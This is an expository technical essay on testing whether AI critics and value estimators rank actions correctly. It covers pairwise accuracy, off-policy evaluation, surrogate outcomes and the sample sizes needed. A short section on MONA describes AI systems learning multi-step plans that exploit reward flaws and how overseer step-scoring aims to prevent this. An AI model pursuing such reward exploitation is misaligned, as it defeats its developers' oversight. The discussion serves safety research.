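Gao and colleagues tested a critic for a 4-billion-parameter model partway through PPO training on ALFWorld. At randomly chosen states, they ran three rollouts for each candidate action and found 195 pairs of actions whose success rates differed.

| Pairs of actions | Share the critic ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| All 195 | 57% |
| Half with the smallest gaps between estimates | 53% |
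| Quarter with the largest gaps between estimates | 71% |
| 12 pairs where one action succeeded in all three rollouts and the other in none | 11 of 12 |

The median gap between the two estimates was only 0.008. An accuracy of 57% on 195 pairs has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the critic may have been barely better than chance overall. With only 12 clear-cut pairs, the true accuracy on those could be as low as 62%.

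The same critic was still very useful for choosing actions. At each step of 274 test games, the model proposed four actions, and Gao and colleagues tried each one in a copy of the environment. Taking the action whose next state had the highest estimate succeeded in 70.4% of games, compared with 56.9% for taking the most common of the four proposals. Checking only for actions that completed the task immediately gave 59.5%, so such actions explain only a little of the gain.

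A critic can have low average accuracy and still be reliable when the choice matters. Suppose 15% of the pairs are decisive, and in the rest the two actions are equally good and their measured success rates differ only by luck. A critic that gets 95% of the decisive pairs right and guesses the others would have an accuracy of

0.15 × 95% + 0.85 × 50% = 57%.

The critic's wrong guesses would do no harm on choices that don't affect the outcome. If winning a game required getting two decisive choices right, and the critic raised the chance of getting each one right from 75% to 84%, the success rate would rise from 56% to 71%. These numbers are illustrative, but they are consistent with the critic's better results on clear-cut pairs.

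The measured accuracy also understates how often the critic was right, because three rollouts per action must have put many of the 195 pairs in the wrong order.

Part of the gain came from information that the agent wouldn't normally have, because opening a cabinet in a copy of the environment reveals its contents before the agent decides whether to open it. When Gao and colleagues hid newly revealed objects from the critic, success was only 59.1%. The critic could still help without this advantage. The researchers trained a world model to predict what the agent would observe after an action, and had the critic value the predicted states. Success was 66.4%, although the world model was exactly right for only 26% of the observations that revealed new objects.

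### Weighting comparisons by past reliability

Large gaps between the critic's estimates were more reliable than small ones, so Gao and colleagues built a training method, WM-PPO, that gives more weight to the critic's more reliable comparisons. At each step, the world model predicts the result of each proposed action, the critic estimates the value of each result, and training makes the action with the highest estimate more likely. The increase is larger when similar comparisons have recently been more reliable.

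To find out, WM-PPO plays a game, returns to a random step, takes a different action and plays to the end again. It sorts the resulting pairs into three groups by the size of the gap between the critic's estimates. For each group, it calculates

gain = (wins − losses) / n,

where a win is a pair in which the preferred action succeeded and the other failed, a loss is the reverse, and n is the number of pairs, including those in which both actions had the same result. The weight is

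n/(n + 40) × gain/0.05,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. It is zero if the group has fewer than 20 pairs. With 12 wins and 6 losses in 60 pairs, the gain is 0.1 and the group gets full weight. With 8 wins and 7 losses in 60 pairs, the weight is 0.2.

This calculation uses only one rollout per action, which is too few to rank a single pair. It works for a group of pairs because luck helps the preferred action as often as the other one, so the effect of luck averages out. The gain estimates how much following the critic raises the chance of success, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

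Gao and colleagues also trained models on ScienceWorld, a harder set of simulated science tasks. Late in training, the preferred action did better in 84% of the large-gap pairs whose results differed, while accuracy in the groups with smaller gaps stayed close to chance. The 84% is high for single rollouts, since even a perfect critic would score only 90% if the true chances of success were 0.75 and 0.25.

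The final WM-PPO models succeeded in 87.5% of ALFWorld games and 52.9% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for PPO with a similar amount of practice in the environment. WM-PPO needed about three to four times as much GPU time. A simpler version of WM-PPO, which uses the comparisons only to train the policy, beat an otherwise identical method without them by 10.0 percentage points on ALFWorld and 6.3 on ScienceWorld. In a single run that gave every comparison full weight, the model improved fastest at first but later no faster than with PPO.

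Liu and colleagues also adjust how much training relies on a critic, but they judge the critic by its predictions and not by its comparisons. Their method, SCALE, adds a second output that predicts the chance of eventual success. It weights the resulting scores for each action by the product of two numbers:

- the reduction in the Brier score compared with always predicting the average success rate;
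- the explained variance.

Neither number measures how well the critic ranks the actions in a decision. In the earlier example, the estimator that ignored the action explained 36.00% of the variation in outcomes and would get a weight of 0.130, while a perfect estimator explained 36.16% and would get 0.131. The weight also falls if every prediction is too high by the same amount, even though the ranking stays the same.

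The weighting still helped in practice. Without it, average scores fell from 51.75 to 48.00 on BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions, and from 49.12 to 45.83 on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. It may help by reducing the critic's influence when its predictions are generally poor. Liu and colleagues also report that SCALE had higher explained variance and a lower, more stable training error than PPO on five benchmarks. They present this as evidence that SCALE trains a better critic, but it doesn't show that the critic ranks actions better.

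### Searching harder for the highest score

A critic that ranks actions better than chance can still lead to bad choices if its worst errors are on the actions it scores highest. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, studied best-of-K selection, in which a system samples K actions and takes the one with the highest score. The scores came from contrastive critics. Given a state and an action, these critics learn to distinguish a goal the agent later reached from an unrelated goal.

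That skill is different from choosing an action. A robot might go straight to a door or take a long detour. In both cases, the critic can easily distinguish the door from an unrelated destination, but choosing well requires it to score the direct route higher.

In theory, an ideal contrastive critic would rank actions correctly. Its score would be

log(p(goal | state, action) / p(goal)) + constant,

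where the probabilities describe which goals the agent reaches later, with more weight on those it reaches sooner. For a fixed state and goal, only p(goal | state, action) depends on the action, so the highest score would go to the action most likely to reach the goal soon. This holds for the policy that produced the training data. A real network trained on limited data need not have this property, and the guarantee doesn't cover the common version that limits scores to the cosine of an angle.

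Singh tested how well trained value models rank actions, using a problem where the true values are known. An agent moves from a point on a plane towards a goal, and the value of a move is minus the distance left to the goal. The training data contained only short moves. The best move was always short, but 71% of the 256 candidate moves were longer than any in the training data.

| Critic | Average regret | Choices longer than any training move |
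|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict values | 0.08 | 1% |
| Contrastive, cosine score | 0.64 | 60% |
| Contrastive, cosine score with extra value training | 0.86 | 78% |
| Contrastive, unlimited score | 0.98 | 94% |
| Random choice | 0.57 | 71% |

All three contrastive critics had higher average regret than random choice, although the cosine critic's results varied too much between training runs to be sure it was worse. As the number of candidates grew, these critics chose moves with higher scores and lower true values.

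This goes beyond the optimizer's curse, which inflates the highest estimate but doesn't necessarily make the choice worse. Here the errors are systematic, and a wider search is more likely to find them. Suppose 1% of the possible actions are bad but score higher than all the good ones. If the system samples K candidates at random and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks one of these bad actions is 1 − 0.99^K, which is 1% with one candidate, 15% with 16 and 92% with 256.

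Singh also tested the critics on a simulated maze with 64 candidate actions per decision. Three separately trained value networks supplied the reference ranking, and Singh kept 688 decisions where these networks could clearly distinguish the candidates. In the table, a regret of 0 means choosing as well as the reference networks, and 1 means choosing an action no better than the average candidate.

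| Critic | Pairs in the reference order | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict values | 95% | 0.04 |
| Contrastive, unlimited score | 70.5% | 0.66 |
| Contrastive, cosine score with extra value training | 68.5% | 0.76 |
| Contrastive, cosine score | 61.5% | 1.15 |

The shares of pairs are converted from Singh's rank correlations, assuming no ties. The cosine critic ordered more than 60% of pairs correctly but chose worse than at random, while Gao and colleagues' critic ordered 57% correctly and greatly improved an agent's choices. Pairwise accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a critic is safe to use for choosing actions. For example, a critic that ranks the worst of five actions first and the other four in the correct order gets six of the ten pairs right but picks the worst action.

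The comparison is biased towards the critic trained to predict values, because the reference networks were trained in a similar way. Singh therefore also carried out the chosen actions in the simulator, following the same policy afterwards each time. The value-trained critic's choices did better than both cosine critics' choices, but not detectably better than those of the contrastive critic with unlimited scores. Changing one action may make little difference if later actions can make up for it.

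The training target seemed to matter more than the network's design. Giving a contrastive critic a more flexible network raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 70.5% to 73%. Training the original network to predict values raised it to 85%.

Other researchers train critics to rank actions correctly. Singh cites RankQ, a 2026 method by Andrew Choi and Wei Xu that adds constraints on which of two actions should score higher. These constraints don't determine the size of the scores, so a critic could satisfy them and still be badly miscalibrated.

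### What the studies measured instead of calibration

The studies' measures of prediction quality don't test calibration, so these results don't show that calibrated critics can rank actions badly.

| Study | Measure of ranking | Measures of prediction quality |
|---|---|---|
| *VinePPO* | Best of five next steps | Explained variance, average error, share of estimates within 0.05 of the true value |
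| Liu and colleagues | Pairs of actions | Explained variance, Brier score |
| Gao and colleagues | Pairs of actions | Explained variance |
| Singh | Order of 64 actions, regret | Ability to tell the right goal from others |

*VinePPO* comes closest to testing calibration. It plots the critic's estimates for steps with a given true value and finds that they are biased, with some hopeless steps rated as good and some good ones as hopeless. But calibrated estimates can also be biased in this way, so the plot doesn't show whether the critic was miscalibrated. Neither does the finding that at most about 65% of its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value.

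The Brier score in Liu and colleagues' method combines miscalibration with the ability to separate successes from failures, so a change in the score could come from either. Singh's contrastive scores are not on a scale of values, so they must be converted before they can be calibrated.

Gao and colleagues use "calibrate" for their weighting of comparisons, which depends on the order of the estimates and the gaps between them, not on whether they match success rates. Their critic's estimates can fall below 0 or above 1. One ScienceWorld task offers a rare comparison of estimates with results. The agent has to select a non-living thing and move it to a box, and it can select the air, which it can't move. Critics from three training runs gave selecting the air values between 0.03 and 0.34, and it failed in all 24 rollouts. They gave going to the hallway values between 0.54 and 0.80, and it succeeded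 in 19 of 24. The estimates varied widely, but every run ranked the two actions correctly.

Rollouts like these could test both properties. Researchers could check calibration by plotting the results in a reliability diagram. They could test how well the critic distinguishes the actions within a decision by subtracting the decision's average from both the estimates and the true values before calculating explained variance. The estimator that explained 99.6% of the variation in true values while ignoring the action would then score 0.

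## How can a ranking be tested when outcomes arrive late or never?

A backtest compares past estimates with outcomes that have since become known. It usually has an outcome only for the action taken in each decision, so it can check calibration but is little help in testing a ranking. Suppose a system always estimates a 0.6 chance of success for action A and 0.5 for action B, and so always takes A. If A succeeds 60% of the time, the backtest shows no error. But B might have succeeded 70% of the time, and the backtest can't show this because B was never taken. Records in which people sometimes took B help only if their reasons for taking it were unrelated to how promising the case was.

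When outcomes arrive late, the cases that resolve first are rarely typical. Suppose an investor gives each of 100 start-ups a 40% chance of success, and after eight years 40 have succeeded. If 45 of the failures come in the first three years and all the successes come later, a backtest at three years contains only those 45 failures, and the investor's estimates look far too high. A strategy whose failures come early would also look worse than one with the same number of failures later. A fair backtest therefore uses only cases old enough for nearly all of them to have resolved.

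### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the chance of success is near 50%, so that each outcome has a variance of 0.25. To check one level of estimate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an analyst needs

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384 resolved cases.

To detect a difference of 2 percentage points between two actions, the analyst needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800 cases per action.

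Here 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The second sample size is about 25 times the first. The smaller margin multiplies it by about six, comparing two noisy averages instead of estimating one doubles it, and the 80% requirement doubles it again. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,570 cases per action.

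The two actions can differ from one decision to the next. If they are always the estimator's first and second choices, the test measures how much better the first choices are on average.

Pairing the results of both actions under the same conditions reduces the number of cases needed. If the two results have a correlation of ρ, the test requires 9,800 × (1 − ρ) pairs.

| Correlation between paired results | Pairs in which the results differ | Pairs needed |
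|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9,800 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4,900 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 980 |

At a correlation of 0.9, only the better action wins in about 3.5% of pairs, and only the worse one wins in about 1.5%. The other 95% of pairs show no difference.

Outside a simulation, nobody can take both actions in the same case. An analyst can still remove some of the noise by subtracting a forecast made before the choice from each outcome. The estimator that explained 36% of the variation in outcomes while ignoring the action can't rank actions, but subtracting its estimates would reduce the number of cases needed to test another estimator's ranking from 9,800 to about 6,300.

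### Random choice among close candidates

The strongest test is to choose at random between the two leading actions when their estimates are close, then compare the outcomes. Random choice removes confounding, and the outcomes come from real cases.

If the first choice really is better by 2 percentage points, choosing by coin toss in 19,600 decisions loses about 196 successes compared with always taking the first choice. Taking the second choice only 10% of the time loses about 109, but the test needs about 54,500 decisions to be equally precise because the smaller group limits its precision. An even split suits an organisation that makes few decisions and whose mistakes do little harm, while the uneven split suits one that makes many decisions.

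Testing only candidates with close estimates keeps losses small, but leaves the estimator's most confident rankings unchecked. If an estimator gave a harmful action 0.9 and a good one 0.4, that pair would never be tested. Results for close pairs also don't carry over to distant ones. In the household games that Gao and colleagues studied, the critic's rankings were close to chance on pairs with similar estimates and much better on pairs with large gaps. Where both actions are safe, choosing at random between distant candidates a small share of the time would test the confident rankings too.

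Outcomes take just as long to arrive in a randomised trial. If they take five years, the trial measures each action's value under the policy followed during those five years. By then, the organisation may have changed both its policy and its estimator.

### Rollouts from a common state

Rollouts have already shown that language-model critics can predict success well but still rank steps poorly. Rollouts also allow paired comparisons of actions, because a simulator can reuse the same random events for both.

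This works as long as each random number applies to the same event in both runs. If one action makes a simulated shop serve an extra customer, every later random number may apply to a different event, and the correlation between the runs weakens. Giving arrivals, purchases and breakdowns separate streams of random numbers helps prevent this. Reusing random numbers helps less with a language model, since one different word early on can lead to an entirely different continuation.

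Rollouts are a weaker test than a randomised trial because they measure values in the simulator. If the real outcome takes ten years, the simulator relies on someone's guess about what happens in those years.

### Using old records to compare new policies

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. Always taking the action a critic ranks highest is itself a policy, so off-policy evaluation can compare two critics. Because it evaluates whole policies rather than single actions, it can show which critic's ranking leads to better choices overall, but not which individual choices are wrong.

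Importance sampling, the simplest method, gives more weight to recorded cases that the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce. If the new policy is twice as likely to take the recorded action, the case counts double. When a case has several steps, its weight is the product of the weights for each step. The estimates are unbiased if the old policy had some chance of taking each action that the new one might take.

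Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill show in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* that unbiased estimates can favour the worse of two policies more than half of the time. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.1 and the other always gives 1. The old policy takes the first action 90% of the time, so it is worth 0.19. The new policy always takes the second, so it is worth 1. The record contains a single case.

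| Action in the record | Probability | Estimate for the old policy | Estimate for the new policy | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1 | 0 | Old (wrong) |
| Second | 10% | 1 | 10 | New (right) |

The estimate for the new policy averages 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is its true value. But that average depends on a tenfold overestimate that occurs 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the worse policy ranks higher.

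In this example, seven recorded cases are enough to bring the chance of a wrong choice below half. If the old policy took the better action only 1% of the time, 69 cases would be needed. Doroudi and colleagues point out that for any number of cases, there is some old policy that makes the wrong choice more likely than the right one.

The problem is especially serious when consequences take a long time. In a second example, an agent is equally likely to start in a 2-step task or an 80-step task. One action earns 1 per step in the short task, and the other earns 1 per step in the long task. The old policy picks between them by coin toss. A policy that nearly always takes the first action is worth about 1.4, and one that nearly always takes the second is worth about 40. The median importance-sampling estimates were 0.98 and 0.01, which ranks the worse policy first.

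The record could show what the better policy earns in the long task only if it included an attempt in which the coin came up the same way nearly 80 times in a row. No realistic record includes such an attempt, so the estimates reflect only the short task. Doroudi and colleagues also report that importance sampling can favour policies that collect a smaller reward early over policies that do better in the long run. They warn of the same bias in systems that users can leave at any time. For example, if a bad teaching policy makes students give up early, importance sampling gives their short records too much weight.

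Doroudi and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to compare policies only when there are enough cases for the size of the weights. Suppose each recorded action was chosen from two by a coin toss, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two policies differ in value by 0.02. Even to guarantee that the better policy is at least as likely to be chosen as the worse one takes about 13,900 cases if the policies make one choice each, and about 3.6 billion if they make ten. This condition is stricter than necessary, and Doroudi and colleagues expect it to rule out comparisons often. The second remedy is to calculate a separate estimate for each length of task and then combine them. This method chose correctly in the example with 2 and 80 steps, but it requires knowing how often each policy leads to each length.

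### Measures that suit a choice

Researchers have traditionally judged these methods by the error in their estimates. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, use three measures in a benchmark called DOPE:

- absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true values;
- rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed;
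- regret@k, the value of the best policy minus the value of the best one among the k policies with the highest estimates.

For N policies without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(N(N² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between each policy's true and estimated rank. Suppose four policies have true values of 0.80, 0.78, 0.60 and 0.40.

| Estimates | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 | Regret@2 |
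|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.68, 0.72, 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |

Judging by absolute error would favour the second set of estimates, which ranks the third-best policy first and the best policy second. Its regret@2 is zero because the best policy is in the top two. This matters when outcomes are slow, because an organisation can use old records to draw up a shortlist and run its randomised trial only on those policies.

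Absolute error can still matter. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 review, notes that someone about to deploy a policy may need to know how good it is in absolute terms to judge the cost and danger. More recent work, such as *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025), still reports all three measures.

The best shortlist sometimes includes a policy with a lower estimate than one it leaves out. Suppose two policies are known to be worth 0.60 and 0.59, and a third has a 30% chance of being worth 0.80 and is otherwise worth 0.37. The third has the lowest average, about 0.50. But if a trial will reveal the true values of two policies, testing the first and third and choosing the better one gives 0.66 on average, against 0.60 for the first two. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, make this general point and propose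 estimating a distribution for each policy's value, then choosing the ranking that does best on the measure that matters. They also found that ranking policies by cautious lower limits, a common practice, doesn't always reduce regret.

### How well off-policy evaluation ranks policies

Fu and colleagues tested eight versions of the main methods on simulated robots, with 10 to 96 policies per task. They ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true value. No method came close to perfect on any of the three measures. The rank correlation was 0.69 in a set of tasks with favourable data, where the methods evaluated policies using the same records the policies had learned from. It was 0.25 in a second set, where many of the records covered a narrow range of behaviour and the policies had learned from other data.

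The best method also depended on the measure. In the harder set, a version of fitted Q evaluation had the lowest absolute error and regret@1, but importance sampling had a better rank correlation. Fitted Q evaluation trains a new critic to estimate the value of one fixed policy from the records, then averages the critic's estimates over the starting states.

*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) compares methods for ranking 96 policies that treat simulated patients with sepsis, where the true value of each policy is known exactly. One method built a model of the patients from 10,000 recorded episodes and tested the policies on it. It gave almost every policy a value close to 0, on a scale from −1 (death) to +1 (survival), yet its rank correlation with the true values was 0.66. Fitted Q evaluation reached 0.89. A hybrid method that researchers often assume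 to be more accurate reached 0.64, less than either of the methods it combines. With every method, the five highest-ranked policies included one that was nearly as good as the best.

These results also come from favourable data. The recorded treatments in the main experiment were random, which rules out the confounding that real medical records may contain.

Off-policy evaluation works best for policies that resemble the recorded one. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies per task with three algorithms. Two of the algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, while the third lets the policy take any action its critic scores highly. On simulated humanoid tasks, the critics' own estimates were highest for the third algorithm's policies, which performed worst. Fitted Q evaluation reduced the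 overestimates, and its rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for the first two algorithms. For the third algorithm, the correlation remained low on the humanoid tasks.

An organisation that has used many policies already knows how the older ones turned out. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses such policies to train a model that predicts only the order of new ones. The paper reports better rank correlation and lower regret than four standard methods in simulated robot tasks. Slow outcomes limit this approach because only the oldest policies then have known results, and those may have little in common with the new candidates.

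### Testing a critic by classifying actions

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) tests a critic without estimating the value of its policy. The method applies to tasks that end in success or failure. The paper calls an action feasible if success is still possible after it, and catastrophic otherwise. Every action in a successful attempt must have been feasible, but the actions in a failed attempt have no label, because a single mistake may have ruined an otherwise good attempt.

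A good critic should give feasible actions higher estimates than catastrophic ones. The simpler of the two scores is

average estimate in successful attempts − average estimate in all attempts.

The other score replaces each average with the share of estimates above a threshold, which is set separately for each critic. Any strictly increasing distortion of the estimates changes neither this score nor the critic's choices. But the usual training error, which compares each estimate with its Q-learning target, would be higher for the distorted critic.

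Avoiding catastrophic actions guarantees a certain level of success. Over T steps, the chance of success is at least

1 − T(ε + c),

where ε is the average chance per step of making the first catastrophic mistake and c is the largest chance that bad luck ruins the attempt after a feasible action. With 20 steps, ε = 0.01 and no bad luck, the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. If c is 0.04, the guarantee falls to zero.

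Irpan and colleagues tested the scores on 15 models that controlled a real robot arm, with success rates from 17% to 91% at picking up unfamiliar objects. The simpler score, computed from 4,000 recorded attempts, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true success rates. A rival measure's correlation fell from about 0.8 in simulation to 0.50 on the real robot. Randomness also weakened the new scores. On a small decision tree, the simpler score's correlation was 0.51 when actions always worked as intended and 0.20 when a random action replaced the chosen one 80% of the time.

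Both scores pool actions from different states, so, like a pooled AUROC, they can be high for a critic that separates promising situations from poor ones but can't rank the actions within them. The high correlation on the robot suggests that critics that separated situations well also led to better choices of action within them, but this may not hold in other tasks. In the simulations by Paine and colleagues, the simpler score was worse at ranking policies than the average value estimate at the start of the task.

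### Early substitutes for a late outcome

If the final outcome is years away, a trial can measure something that happens sooner. A school might use a test after one month in place of an exam at the end of the year. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and their colleagues developed a way to combine several early results into one prediction, called a surrogate index. An analyst takes older cases in which both the early results and the final outcome are known, and fits

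index = E[final outcome | early results, features of the case].

The analyst then calculates the index for each case in the new trial and compares its average between the two actions. This gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- the new trial is free of confounding, as when the choice is random;
- the action affects the final outcome only through the early results;
- early results predict the final outcome in the same way in the old cases and the new ones.

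The second assumption often fails. Suppose a school compares drilling pupils on test questions with explaining the ideas behind them, and builds the index from older records in which half the pupils were taught each way.

| | Drilling | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the early test | 70% | 50% |
| Pass the exam, among those who passed the test | 60% | 80% |
| Pass the exam, among those who failed the test | 20% | 40% |
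| Exam pass rate predicted by the index | 58% | 50% |
| Actual exam pass rate | 48% | 60% |

The early test predicts exam results well. In the older records, 68% of pupils who passed the test also passed the exam, compared with 33% of those who failed it. The test also predicts results well under each teaching method. But it ranks the methods in the wrong order, because explanation helps pupils in the exam in ways the test doesn't measure.

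A substitute therefore has to rank the actions in the same order as the final outcome does, and a correlation between the two across cases doesn't show that it will. Much of that correlation can come from differences between pupils, which are the same whichever method the school picks. The second assumption is sufficient but not necessary, because the index would still have ranked the methods correctly if the direct benefit of explanation had been small compared with drilling's advantage in the test.

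Finished experiments have both early and final results, so they can be used to check directly whether early rankings predict final ones. If the early winner was also the final winner in 16 out of 20 experiments, luck is an unlikely explanation, because picking winners by coin toss would do that well less than 1% of the time. This evidence applies to new actions of a similar kind. A method designed to raise the early score is a different kind of action, and its early score may well not predict its final result.

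When the assumptions hold, the index also reduces noise. In the school example it is either 0.68 or 0.33, so it varies much less than the exam result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,300 pupils per method instead of 9,800, ignoring any error in the index.

### Outcomes that never arrive

When outcomes never resolve, or resolve too late to be useful, an evaluator can still check whether the estimates are consistent with each other. The value of a state should equal the average value of the actions the policy might take there. An estimate should not predictably rise or fall over time, because the earlier estimate should already include any expected change. A person or model that compares options should give the same answer when the options appear in a different order.

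An estimator that fails such a check has something wrong with it, but passing is little evidence that it ranks actions correctly. An estimator that returns 0.5 for everything passes all the checks, and so does one that reports the chance of failure, 1 − Q, as the chance of success. The second estimator's values average correctly over actions and don't drift as the task goes on, but they rank every pair of actions in reverse, and only outcomes can reveal this.

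Experiments confirm that consistency is a weak guide to ranking. The training error that Irpan and colleagues used for comparison measures how well each estimate agrees with the next one. Its rank correlation with true performance was negative in simulated grasping (−0.37 and −0.51) but positive with the real robot (0.48). In the sepsis simulations, Tang and Wiens found a rank correlation below 0.3 for scores based on this kind of error.

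Someone who forecasts the effects of policies over 30 years can also rank policies by their effects over one year and three years, and those rankings can be checked against real outcomes. Poor short-term rankings are strong evidence against trusting the 30-year ones, but good short-term rankings are weaker evidence in favour, because accuracy may fall as forecasts reach further ahead, as it did for the critics that Liu and colleagues tested. Testing over several periods shows how fast it falls. If accuracy were 75% at one month, 65% at six months and 58% at two years, there would be little reason to expect better than guessing at ten years.

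### An overseer who scores each step

Some proposals for training AI systems rely on value estimates that outcomes never correct. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI system gets credit for an action if a reward follows later, so it can learn multi-step plans that exploit a flaw in the reward. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). An overseer scores each step by how good it looks for the long run, and training bases the step's reward on that score and the step's immediate results, but not on anything that happens later.

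The overseer's score acts as a value estimate, and training depends mainly on how it ranks the steps available in the same state. If the overseer overrates steps that look tidy or ambitious, training will reinforce those steps, because a later failure doesn't change the score.

Developers can still test such scores outside training. They could return to a state in a sandbox, try each of the two highest-scoring steps from there, and let the system finish the task each time. If the tasks take months, they could start with similar tasks that take an hour. The system itself should finish the task, because an overseer who imagines an expert carrying on may prefer a clever step that would work for the expert but that the system can't follow up.

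If developers repeatedly use the test results to adjust the overseer's scores so that they match final outcomes, those outcomes indirectly influence training again, which could remove some of the protection against long exploitative plans. Using the tests only for occasional audits limits this risk.

### Do actions forecast to be better by d turn out better by d?

To test a ranking, an analyst can adapt the reliability diagram and plot differences in outcomes against differences in estimates. Estimated differences are calibrated if

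E[Q(a) − Q(b) | v(a) − v(b) = d] = d for every d.

The test uses decisions in which the system chose by coin toss between its two leading actions. For each decision, the analyst records the difference between the two actions' estimates, then groups the decisions by that difference. Within each group, the analyst takes the success rate when the higher-ranked action was chosen and subtracts the success rate when the lower-ranked action was chosen. The result should be close to the group's average difference in estimates.

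| Forecast difference | Cases per action to tell it from zero |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9,800 |
| 0.05 | 1,570 |
| 0.10 | 390 |
| 0.20 | 94 |

Large forecast differences therefore take little data to test, and they matter most to the decision. Fitting one line through all the groups, with actual differences plotted against forecast differences, uses the data more efficiently than testing each group alone. A slope of 1 means that the forecast differences are the right size, and a slope of 0 means that they do not help predict the actual ones. A slope between 0 and 1 is likely if the estimates are unbiased but noisy. For example, if the true differences and the errors in them are both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, an action forecast to be better by 0.10 will turn out better by 0.05 on average. The action with the higher estimate is still the better choice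 on average, but switching to it is not worthwhile if the switch itself loses 0.06.

Errors shared by all the actions in a decision don't affect this test, but it catches errors that an ordinary reliability diagram misses. In the earlier example where two perfectly calibrated estimates always led to the worse action, the estimator forecast an advantage of 0.1 for its first choice every time, but the first choice was worse by 0.2. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss in each case would have an 80% chance of revealing this after about 90 cases of each action.
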